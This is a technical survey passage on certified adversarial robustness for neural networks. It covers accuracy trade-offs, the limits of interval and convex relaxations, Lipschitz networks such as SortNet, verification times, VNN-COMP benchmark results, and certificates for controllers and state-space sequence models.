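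The printed tables contain only a few points from each front. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) released 145 trained networks from the verified fronts, with their accuracies, in *Pareto-front models for Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms*, so users have many more to choose from. Before relying on one, a user should measure both accuracies again on images that were not used in the search.

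## Why provable networks lose clean accuracy

Certified networks misclassify far more clean images than ordinary networks of the same architecture. Researchers have proposed several explanations, more than one of which can be true. Robustness and accuracy may conflict in the task itself, or interval proofs may not work for good classifiers. Training may restrict networks more than a proof requires, ReLU networks may be a poor choice, or the training sets may be too small.

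### A task in which robustness costs accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has two kinds of features:

- x₁ equals y with probability p, for example 0.95, and −y otherwise.
- Each of d weak features comes from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

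A single weak feature barely predicts the label, but with d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the average of all of them has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. An attacker with ε = 2η = 0.06 can shift every weak feature until its mean is −ηy, and the average's sign is then wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only x₁ is right 95% of the time, and no attacker with ε below 1 can change that.

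Tsipras and colleagues prove that for ε ≥ 2η, a classifier with clean accuracy 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

δ · p/(1 − p).

An attacked input whose x₁ is correct looks exactly like an unaltered input from the other class whose x₁ is wrong. Inputs with a wrong x₁ make up 5% of the data. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy errs on 1% of all inputs, so it misclassifies at most a fifth of that 5%. The attacked inputs that look like them have the opposite label, so it classifies at most a fifth of those correctly. Inputs with a correct x₁ make up the other 95% of the data, so robust accuracy is at most 19%.

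More training data would not help here, because the conflict between accuracy and robustness comes from the data distribution itself. In experiments on images, adversarial training improved clean accuracy when the training set was small, most clearly on MNIST, and reduced it as the set grew. If a lack of data were the only cause of the trade-off, clean accuracy should have suffered less with larger training sets.

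### How far apart real image classes are

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked whether classes of real images overlap as the classes in this task do. They measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any single input value, with pixel values between 0 and 1. If two images are more than 2ε apart, the boxes around them do not overlap. The table gives the smallest distance between images of different classes, leaving out a few duplicates and very noisy images.

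| Dataset | Usual ε | 2ε | Within the training set | Between test and training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

They also prove that if all classes are at least 2r apart, a perfectly accurate classifier exists that is robust at radius r. It computes the distance from the input to the nearest possible image of each class and picks the class with the smallest distance. Moving an image by less than r changes each of these distances by less than r. The distance to the correct class starts at zero and stays below r, while the others start at 2r or more and stay above r.

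Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not inherent in image classification, unlike in Tsipras and colleagues' example, where the classes overlap because x₁ can have the wrong sign for the label and the weak features can take any value. But the distance classifier needs every possible image of a class, not only the training images. Distances between a few tens of thousands of photographs don't show that whole classes are separate.

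A robust classifier can also exist without being learnable. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that for any size of training set there are two-class tasks with these properties:

- Some classifier has 100% robust accuracy.
- A learning algorithm finds a linear classifier with 100% clean accuracy.
- Every learning algorithm has an average robust accuracy below 51%.

Suppose one input value is +0.01 for one class and −0.01 for the other, and the remaining values form a pattern whose class follows no rule. The small value is enough for perfect clean accuracy, but an attacker with ε = 0.1 can flip its sign. If the patterns are far apart, a complete list of them and their classes would give a robust classifier, but nobody can infer the classes of patterns missing from the training set.

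Yang and colleagues' experiments suggest that adversarial training has a problem of this kind. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.031, their adversarially trained network withstood PGD on about 93% of training images but only 43.5% of test images. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, raised accuracy under PGD from 48.6% to 52.3% for one TRADES network without reducing clean accuracy. Dropout did not help plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

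Tsipras and colleagues had allowed that robust and accurate classifiers might exist for a given benchmark. Even if they do, some of a network's accuracy may come from brittle features, which robust training removes. The two groups therefore disagree more about whether the trade-off is inevitable than about what happens in current networks.

None of this explains why certified networks are less accurate than adversarially trained ones, since the task is the same for both. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the gap between these two groups accounts for most of the lost clean accuracy.

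### What interval proofs can express

Interval bounds are loose on most networks, but another network may compute the same function and have tight bounds. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) proves that for every continuous function f on a closed and bounded region and every tolerance δ > 0, there is a ReLU network whose interval bounds on any box in the region are within δ of f's true minimum and maximum on that box.

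Take a function that is 1 up to x = 0, falls to 0 at x = 1 and stays there. Two networks compute it exactly:

1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1)  and  ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)).

For x between 0 and 2, the function ranges from 0 to 1. Interval arithmetic gives −1 to 2 for the first network and 0 to 1 for the second, where the outer ReLU clips the error.

The general proof also uses clipping. It cuts the function's range into thin slices and builds each slice from clipped bumps on a grid, which limits the interval error to the height of a few slices. Even two grid cells per input value would mean 2³⁰⁷² cells for CIFAR-10, so the construction is impractical. Baader and colleagues do not settle how large such a network must be or whether training can find it. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) extends the theorem to a broad class of other activation functions.

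Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, found a limit with just three points on a line. The points −2 and 2 belong to one class and 0 to the other, so a classifier can be robust at all three for every radius below 1. No ReLU network of any shape lets interval arithmetic prove this for every such radius. The following networks, with a between 0 and 1, show how close one can get:

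m(x) = (1 − a) − ReLU(x − a) − ReLU(−x − a).

The output is positive between −1 and 1 and negative outside, as required. On a box from −r to r with r above a, each ReLU ranges from 0 to r − a, so the interval lower bound is (1 − a) − 2(r − a). This bound is positive only for r below (1 + a)/2, which is 0.5 for a = 0 and 0.95 for a = 0.9 but never reaches 1. In general, if a ReLU network has the same output at two points, the interval bounds for some box strictly between them include that output. This applies to any network that solves the three-point task, because its output is zero at both −1 and 1.

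This is consistent with the existence theorem, because a suitable network exists for each fixed radius below 1, even though no single network works for all of them. Mirman and colleagues say their result explains the gap between certified and ordinary accuracy, but that claim goes further than their result supports. On CIFAR-10, half the smallest measured distance between classes is more than three times the largest radius commonly used, so the benchmark is far from the impossible case.

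Their other theorem covers smaller radii but only networks with one hidden layer. It considers points spaced two units apart on a line, with alternating classes and a network that outputs exactly +1 or −1 at each point. Interval arithmetic cannot prove robustness at radius α for all of the points once there are ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 of them, which is 9 points for α = 0.5 and 25 for α = 0.1. Yet a robust network with one hidden layer exists for any number of points. The interval error builds up because a neuron that becomes active along the line stays active and keeps adding width.

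### Relaxing neurons separately or together

Tighter relaxations have limits too. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) asks which functions some ReLU network can compute with exact bounds on every box. For piecewise linear functions of one input, intervals allow this for those that only rise or only fall, and linear relaxations also allow it for convex ones. With two inputs, even the triangle relaxation fails for max(x, y), whatever finite network one chooses. Yet a single ReLU computes this function:

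max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y).

For x and y between 0 and 1, the true maximum of this network is 1. The triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5, and interval arithmetic gives 2.

These relaxations enclose each ReLU separately. A multi-neuron relaxation encloses several ReLUs together, so it can rule out combinations of outputs that never occur. In the reversed network from the first section, 3.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the triangle bound at ε = 0.7 was −0.1, but the true minimum was 0.1. The smallest convex region containing all joint values of the two ReLUs gives exactly 0.1, because the margin is linear in those values. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) notes that enclosing k ReLUs jointly is as precise as any layer-by-layer relaxation can be if no layer has more than k neurons. With multi-neuron relaxations, networks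 with one hidden layer can express every piecewise linear function of one input exactly, including the three-point classifiers above.

Certification needs only a positive margin on the boxes around the data, whereas these theorems require exact bounds on every box. Branch and bound can also make up for a loose relaxation. The theorems therefore do not show how much accuracy a trained network loses because of the restrictions.

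### What bound training does to a network

In CTBENCH, Mao and colleagues first estimated how fragmented the trained networks' loss surfaces are. Unstable neurons divide the box around each image into separate linear pieces, so the researchers drew 50 random points from each box and counted the neurons that switched on or off between them. This sampling can miss unstable neurons, but for certified networks the count came very close to the upper limit from interval bounds.

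On MNIST, adversarial training produced a much smaller share of switching neurons than ordinary training, and certified training produced an even smaller share. At ε = 0.1, the IBP network had a third as many as the network trained with EDAC, an improved form of adversarial training. Having fewer switching neurons makes a network locally smoother, so attacks on it are more reliable. This helps to explain why a single attack step is often enough in certified training.

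For each of the 10,000 MNIST test images, they also counted how many of six certified networks, each trained with a different method, could be proved robust. The expected counts assume that the networks fail independently.

| | Certified for none | Expected | Certified for all six | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.1 | 93 | 0 | 9,743 | 9,062 |
| ε = 0.3 | 452 | 0 | 9,180 | 6,816 |

At ε = 0.3, the average network fails on about 619 images, so almost three quarters of its failures are common to all six networks. Mao and colleagues suggest that some images are intrinsically difficult, and they found the same pattern with other datasets and architectures. However, all six methods use interval bounds, so the shared failures could come from the task or from the restriction those bounds impose. Checking whether adversarially trained networks fail on the same images would help separate these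 explanations.

Sparser activations are a less convincing explanation. Shi and colleagues had shown that interval training switches neurons off, which researchers believed was harmful. But at ε = 0.1 on MNIST, TAPS and MTL-IBP left fewer neurons active than IBP and still had better clean and certified accuracy. At ε = 0.3, they kept more neurons active than IBP. On CIFAR-10, none of the certified methods kept more neurons active at the large radius. Inactive neurons therefore do not always reduce accuracy, although a network may need more active ones when the radius is large.

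The restriction can even help on inputs outside the perturbation box. On MNIST-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to the digits, networks with certified training were often more accurate than those with ordinary training, but they failed when the brightness changed.

Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, provide evidence from another kind of perturbation. They studied when a verifier can reuse one proof for many related questions about an image. They used 1,000 questions per image, each allowing arbitrary changes to between 1 and 30 random pixels. They tested networks with seven fully connected layers of 200 neurons each and measured, for each layer, the share of neurons that stay stable in at least a given fraction of the questions.

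In the first layer, this share usually fell quickly as the required fraction rose, but on MNIST it fell less after SABR and TAPS training. Later layers were more stable. Proofs were generally easier to reuse on SABR and TAPS networks than on PGD-trained or ordinary ones, and reuse was usually easier where stability was higher. CIFAR-10 was an exception: the early layers of PGD-trained and ordinary networks were also very stable, but proofs could rarely be reused.

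Stability also did not guarantee a proof. When larger sets of pixels could change, the incomplete verifier proved so much less on SABR and TAPS networks that Das and colleagues left those networks out of their final tests. The networks had been trained for small changes to every pixel, which evidently does not prepare a network for large changes to a few pixels.

### Networks that cannot change faster than their input

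SortNet, the specialised network without ReLUs mentioned in the previous section, avoids the difficulty of unstable neurons altogether. It is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that if no input value changes by more than ε, no class score changes by more than ε. In the worst case the correct score falls by ε and a wrong one rises by ε, so

margin at x′ ≥ margin at x − 2ε.

The network is provably robust at x if its smallest margin there is greater than 2ε. A margin of 0.08, for example, certifies every radius below 0.04, which includes 8/255 ≈ 0.031. Checking this takes one ordinary pass through the network, with no interval bounds or branching. The same argument provides the guarantee for the distance classifier of Yang and colleagues.

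A chain of layers is 1-Lipschitz if each layer is. Sorting is one operation that such a layer can use, because if no value in a list changes by more than 0.1, no entry of the sorted list does either. Another is the distance from the input to a fixed point.

Multiplying the largest possible growth factors of a ReLU network's layers gives a similar bound, but it is often loose. In the two-input network from the first section, each layer can double a change, so the product is 4 and the bound on the margin is 1.5 − 4ε. This equals the interval bound, which certified only half the true radius. SortNet avoids this by limiting every layer's growth factor from the start.

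Melis and colleagues list SortNet's published results next to those of AD-CERT. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then certified accuracy.

| Setting | SortNet | AD-CERT |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.01% / 98.14% | 99.25% / 98.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.46% / 93.40% | 98.85% / 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.72% / 56.94% | 79.21% / 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.84% / 40.39% | 53.69% / 35.84% |
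| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 25.69% / 18.18% | 40.06% / 28.19% |

At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, SortNet is better than ReLU networks on both measures, so the task allows higher accuracy than ReLU networks reach at this radius. At 2/255, SortNet performs about as well as plain interval training. A likely reason is that its Lipschitz limit applies to the whole input space, however small the radius, whereas methods such as MTL-IBP can weaken their interval term.

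### Generated training images

In *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data*, Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2024) tested whether certified networks need more training images. They used up to ten million images generated by a diffusion model trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. Each epoch used 70% generated images and 30% real ones. The table shows the effect at 8/255 on SortNet and on ℓ∞-dist Net, another 1-Lipschitz network.

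| Network | Clean, real images only | Certified | Clean, with generated images | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞-dist Net | 57.19% | 34.00% | 62.02% | 37.53% |
| SortNet with dropout | 53.38% | 39.72% | 53.29% | 41.32% |
| SortNet without dropout | 54.81% | 36.50% | 54.75% | 41.78% |

The best result is 1.39 points above SortNet's published certified accuracy. Each result comes from a single run, and Altstidl and colleagues warn that changing the random seed or a minor setting can shift certified accuracy by half a point to a point. The 5.3-point gain without dropout is too large to be explained by such changes. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, SortNet's certified accuracy rose from 9.20% to 17.28%.

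Extra generated images helped most when a network had been overfitting. With real images only and 3,000 epochs, removing dropout from SortNet widened the gap between training and test accuracy from 4.2 to 12.9 points and lowered certified accuracy. With generated images, removing dropout raised certified accuracy slightly. SortNet's clean accuracy hardly changed, so the gain in certified accuracy came from larger margins on test images. Many images had a certified radius far above the target, which suggests that the network uses some of its limited flexibility for more robustness than the target requires.

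The gains mostly stopped at about one million generated images. Altstidl and colleagues contrast this with earlier work on adversarial training, where going from one million to 100 million images still added about 2.5 points. They suggest that Lipschitz networks need less data to close the gap between training and test loss. They also cite work that attributes a limit on certified accuracy to unavoidable overlap between classes, which would support Tsipras and colleagues. Once there is enough data, further progress has to come from larger networks or better methods.

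In the 260-epoch MTL-IBP runs with an interval weight of 0.5, certified accuracy fell from 35.08% without generated images to 32.04% with 100,000 and to zero with five million, while clean accuracy rose from 53.69% to 94.60%. (The table's caption appears to swap the two measures, since certified accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy.) Altstidl and colleagues conclude that the method cannot use the extra data. But a clean accuracy of almost 95% looks like the result of ordinary training, so the interval term may have stopped affecting training in these runs. If so, the cause could be the training setup rather than a limit of ReLU networks.

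### Small and large radii compared

At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the strongest evidence is for over-regularisation. In CTBENCH, replacing plain interval training with MTL-IBP raised clean accuracy by 11 points and certified accuracy by 8, with the same architecture and images. Networks with looser interval bounds also had consistently higher certified accuracy. The robustness task itself is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since adversarial training at this radius lowers clean accuracy by less than three points. Much of the remaining loss probably depends on the verifier, because a faster one would allow a weaker interval term.

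At 8/255, the same change of method raised clean accuracy by almost six points but certified accuracy by only 0.1. SortNet and the generated images had a larger effect on certified accuracy at this radius, but clean accuracy stayed near 55%. Adversarial training without proof also loses 12 to 18 points of clean accuracy here, so robustness itself accounts for much of the loss. The distances Yang and colleagues measured suggest that a better classifier exists, but not that it can be learned from the available images.

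The experiments do not fully separate the effect of architecture from the effect of data. Altstidl and colleagues tested SortNet with generated images at 8/255 but not at 2/255, where the ReLU networks are ahead, so it is unknown whether extra data would help SortNet there.

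## How far the methods reach: verification time, larger networks, controllers and sequence models

Training for provability makes proofs shorter, but finishing them can still take far longer than training the network. Kaulen and colleagues ran the branch-and-bound verifier α,β-CROWN on the networks from their Pareto fronts, with one modern GPU and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The table gives the average time per test image in seconds.

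| Training | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 7.4 | 13.7 | 16.3 |
| CROWN-IBP | 27.1 | 9.1 | 15.1 |
| SABR | 52.0 | 15.5 | 45.7 |
| MTL-IBP | 47.4 | 11.7 | 37.4 |

Verifying a single MTL-IBP network on the 10,000 test images at 2/255 takes about 131 hours. Verifying the ten networks on that front took about 1,300 hours, more than five times as long as the search that trained 300 networks to find them. On TinyImageNet, the search took 1,577 hours and verification took 208. Kaulen and colleagues attribute the long verification time at 2/255 to the large gain that complete verifiers bring there. In the other settings, fast incomplete methods often certify most of the provably robust images.

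### Short and long time limits

Most of this time goes to a few images. When Kaulen and colleagues cut the time limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 to 100 seconds, the total at 2/255 fell from 1,311 to 208 hours for MTL-IBP and from 1,585 to 227 for SABR. These are reductions by factors of 6.3 and 7, although they describe the saving as more than a factor of ten. The MTL-IBP totals also imply that at least 4.4% of the images ran past 100 seconds on those networks, and that these images used at least 93% of the 1,311 hours.

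Most of the same networks still came out as Pareto-optimal under the shorter limit. On TinyImageNet, a limit of 250 seconds was enough, and it roughly halved the total time. Kaulen and colleagues therefore want certified training to produce networks that are quick to verify, rather than have researchers raise the time limit to certify a few more images. Their main concern is that long limits restrict the research to groups with large computing clusters. Quick verification also matters in practice because a certificate covers only one image. A system that needed a proof for each new input would have to wait for it every time.

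Long time limits still matter for final results, because the fronts keep moving towards higher certified accuracy as the limit grows, even when the same networks stay on them. A short limit can also favour small networks, as Kaulen and colleagues note of their own comparison of architectures, which used a 300-second limit.

Six MTL-IBP networks in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* show how a time limit can obscure verification results. Kaulen trained them for the Challenging Certified Training benchmark and checked each on 10,000 test images, again with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The wide version has twice as many filters in each convolutional layer.

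| Setting | Network | Clean | Certified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

At 2/255, the standard network has higher clean and certified accuracy than any network on the published fronts or either distillation method. The wide network's certified accuracy is almost six points lower, but its true robust accuracy could be as high as 74.6%, compared with at most 72.6% for the standard network. Only a longer or faster search could show which is more robust.

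### Trained networks in the verification competition

The benchmark contains 60 problems, ten from each network. Kaulen chose them to cover a range of difficulty, including 18 that α,β-CROWN had failed to solve within 1,000 seconds. In the competition, with an average limit of six minutes, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 33, and the next verifier solved 20. A deliberately simple entry, which runs PGD and then CROWN without any branching, found 11 counterexamples but no proofs.

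Several other benchmarks in the VNN-COMP 2026 report use networks trained for robustness or verifiability. The table gives the results of α,β-CROWN, which won.

| Benchmark | Training | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenging Certified Training | MTL-IBP | about 17 million or more | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | With CROWN bounds | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
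| Residual network, TinyImageNet | With CROWN bounds | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Fully connected networks, three datasets | Ordinary, IBP or set-based | 0.6–1.1 million | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10, 1/255 | PGD, one with a weak IBP term | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Sentence classifiers | PGD | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | Presumably ordinary | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

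These shares do not show which kind of training makes proofs easiest. For the residual networks and the transformers, the proposers removed images that plain CROWN-style bounds could certify, so the easiest proofs are missing. The VGG-16 problems range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values, and those that let fewer values change restrict the network's behaviour far more than a full box does. The fully connected networks come closest to a controlled comparison, because one architecture was trained in three ways on each dataset, but the published totals combine all three.

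The transformer result should also be read with caution. Another verifier, ACT, claimed proofs for all 200 problems, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. The benchmark's proposers had removed nearly every image with a known adversarial example, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose an unsound verifier.

### What faster verifiers have changed

In 2018, Xiao and colleagues' verifier needed almost seven minutes per image just to set up the problem for their larger CIFAR-10 network at a radius of 8/255. At the same radius, verifying the seven-layer network, which has about 230,000 ReLUs on CIFAR-10, now takes an average of 12 seconds after MTL-IBP training. Better algorithms account for only part of the change, because the older verifier ran on eight processor cores and the newer one on a GPU, and the networks were trained differently.

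Verifiers are still improving. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe an addition to α,β-CROWN called Clip-and-Verify, which removes parts of a sub-problem that cannot contain a counterexample and tightens the bounds on hidden neurons. Its developers report that it cut the total running time by more than half on controllers of the kind discussed below. The runner-up in the 2026 competition was Vibecheck, a new verifier that its developers built in two months with an AI coding agent, Claude Code. It scored 2,279 points in the main track, against 2,344 for α,β-CROWN.

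Special training is still necessary, because even faster verifiers fail on adversarially trained networks such as Melis and colleagues' teacher networks. But faster verifiers let training rely less on interval bounds. At 2/255, MTL-IBP networks take six times as long to verify as plain IBP networks, but can be certified on about nine percentage points more images.

A separate penalty on unstable ReLUs, such as the RS loss, can still be useful for networks trained without bounds, as Xu and colleagues' speedups show. It adds little after interval training, which already stabilises almost all ReLUs.

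Unstable neurons alone also hinder the best verifiers less than they once did. The 2026 benchmark built with ReluSplitter, the tool that adds unstable neurons without changing a network's output, includes original and altered networks of up to 625,000 parameters. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 problems, while the entry without branching solved 52. The time limit for the altered networks was three times the usual one.

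### Controllers with a proof of stability

When a neural network controls a machine, the property to prove often concerns a whole region of states rather than a small box around each data point. A controlled system is Lyapunov stable if it stays close to the target state whenever it starts close enough, and asymptotically stable if it also converges to that state.

The usual proof relies on a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and decreases at every step. If V decreases wherever it is below some value c, and the states with V < c form a bounded region inside the one that was checked, no trajectory can leave this bounded region, which is then called a region of attraction. V can be a neural network trained together with the controller, and a verifier has to prove that V decreases from every state in the region.

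One interval bound over such a large region would be far too loose. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound* (Shi, Hsieh and Zhang, 2024) therefore moves the splitting into training. The method, CT-BaB, divides the region into boxes, computes a bound on the violation in each, and trains the networks to reduce those bounds. During training it keeps splitting the boxes that are hardest to verify.

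Smaller boxes can give tighter bounds. For example, when x is between 0 and 1, x − 0.5x is never negative, but interval arithmetic treats the two terms as independent and gives a lower bound of −0.5. Splitting the range at 0.5 raises the lower bound to −0.25 on the left half and 0 on the right, so only the left half needs another split.

This works because controllers have few inputs. With six inputs, cutting every side in half gives only 64 boxes.

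The 2025 and 2026 competitions both included a controller trained with CT-BaB for a quadrotor drone that moves in a vertical plane. The benchmark's network has six inputs and 275 parameters. Each problem requires a proof over a ring of states, c₁ < V(x) < c₂. In 2026, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each proved 68 of the 80 problems and found counterexamples for the other 12, under time limits averaging about 27 seconds. No other verifier proved any, so even a network this small can be hard to verify when the proof has to cover a wide region.

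The proof also applies only to a simplified model of the drone. The equations of motion are replaced with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them, so that the whole problem contains only ReLUs. A guarantee for the physical drone would have to account for the error of that approximation.

### Sequence models and long contexts

Language models and other sequence models read one token after another, and an attacker may be able to add text of any length. A verifier that unrolls the whole sequence needs more computation as the sequence grows. In *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) asked when interval bounds can cover contexts of unlimited length with a fixed amount of computation.

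They studied state-space models such as Mamba, and related recurrent networks, which summarise everything read so far in a state of fixed size. In the simplest case, each entry of the state changes according to

hₜ = aₜ·hₜ₋₁ + uₜ,

where aₜ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the model remembers and uₜ is the new contribution. Both depend on the recent input but not on the state. If their limits stay the same at every step, with centres a_c and u_c and radii a_r and u_r, the interval for h settles at

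centre c* = u_c/(1 − a_c),  radius r* = (a_r·|c*| + u_r)/(1 − a_c − a_r).

Suppose a lies between 0.88 and 0.92 and u between 0.99 and 1.01. The interval then has centre 10 and radius 2.625, so once the state is between 7.375 and 12.625, no permitted input can move it out, however long the text. If a were exactly 0.9, the radius would be only 0.1, so almost all of the width comes from not knowing a exactly.

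Xie and Alanwar prove this more generally. If every aₜ is non-negative and acts on one entry of the state at a time, as in Mamba, repeating the step adds no looseness beyond that of the intervals for aₜ and uₜ. Computing those intervals can still introduce a lot of looseness, and it did in their ordinarily trained models.

In other models, a step also rotates the state. The new box must then enclose the rotated one, which makes it larger, and the excess grows with every step. In one of their examples, each step turns a two-dimensional state by 45 degrees and shrinks it to 85% of its length, with a small input of size ε added. The true state stays within 4.7ε of zero, but after 50 steps the interval radius exceeds 22,000ε. Using discs instead of boxes avoids this growth for fixed rotations. For LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network, they constructed a stable example whose interval width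 approaches a limit of at least 0.94, however small ε is.

A certificate for stacks of Mamba-like layers covers any number of repetitions of a stretch of text placed before a document, even if each copy is perturbed differently. The computation it requires depends on the length of the repeated text but not on the number of repetitions. Another version covers any context built from a given set of tokens, but it was informative mainly when the set contained a single token.

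Training also has to take long contexts into account, because a robust loss computed on short documents gives no information about parts of the state that change over spans longer than those documents. Xie and Alanwar therefore put the repeated-context bound into the loss from the start. On one task, small models based on minGRU, a simplified recurrent network, kept clean accuracy above 80% in every training run. Their share of documents certified for any number of repetitions was within a few points of the share certified without added context. With the same loss, Mamba's clean accuracy fell below 78% in two of three runs.

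Part of this robustness may come from forgetting. After 4,096 tokens, the minGRU-type models retained no detectable evidence of the document. On a separate memory task, the certificates held only when a cap limited how long the state could retain information, and the cap had to be twice the span the task required. The results show that certificates for unlimited contexts are possible for small models and restricted kinds of text, but they are far from a guarantee for a large language model.

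### The largest networks and datasets

VGG-16, with 138 million parameters, is the largest network in the 2026 competition, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of the network's problems. However, certified accuracy cannot be calculated from 18 selected problems, and some of them allow changes to only a few pixels.

ReLU networks trained to be provable against changes to every pixel have been trained at a smaller scale. The wide seven-layer network has about 35 million parameters on CIFAR-10, most of them in one fully connected layer. The largest dataset in the recent work on certified training is ImageNet64, where CC-DIST's clean accuracy was below 30%. In the table of MTL-IBP networks, doubling the width raised clean accuracy in all three settings but raised certified accuracy only on TinyImageNet.

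### What a certificate for small pixel changes leaves out

A certificate for a box applies to one image, one radius and one kind of change. Certified accuracy estimates how often such proofs succeed on similar images, and it may differ for images from another camera or place. Kaulen and colleagues caution that their findings may not hold for perturbations more complex than a box.

Verifiers can handle some other changes if these can be described as a set of inputs. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of the 100 problems in a competition benchmark on camera movements in indoor scenes, but the movements were only around a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. It also solved all 72 problems in another benchmark, which uses a generative network to produce sheared digits. A proof there covers only the images the generator can produce, which may not include every sheared digit a person could write.

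How far a proof can be trusted also depends on the software that produced it. The 2026 competition included 60 problems on networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples. On these, α,β-CROWN gave one incorrect answer and NeuralSAT, another leading verifier, gave eight. In the long term, the organisers aim to require verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check.

Many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, but a deployed network rounds at every step, in ways that depend on the hardware, so a proof may not hold for it. In 2025, the organisers found inputs that violated a property on one machine but not on another. Xie and Alanwar state that their certificates hold for the network in exact arithmetic, not for a deployed 32-bit version.
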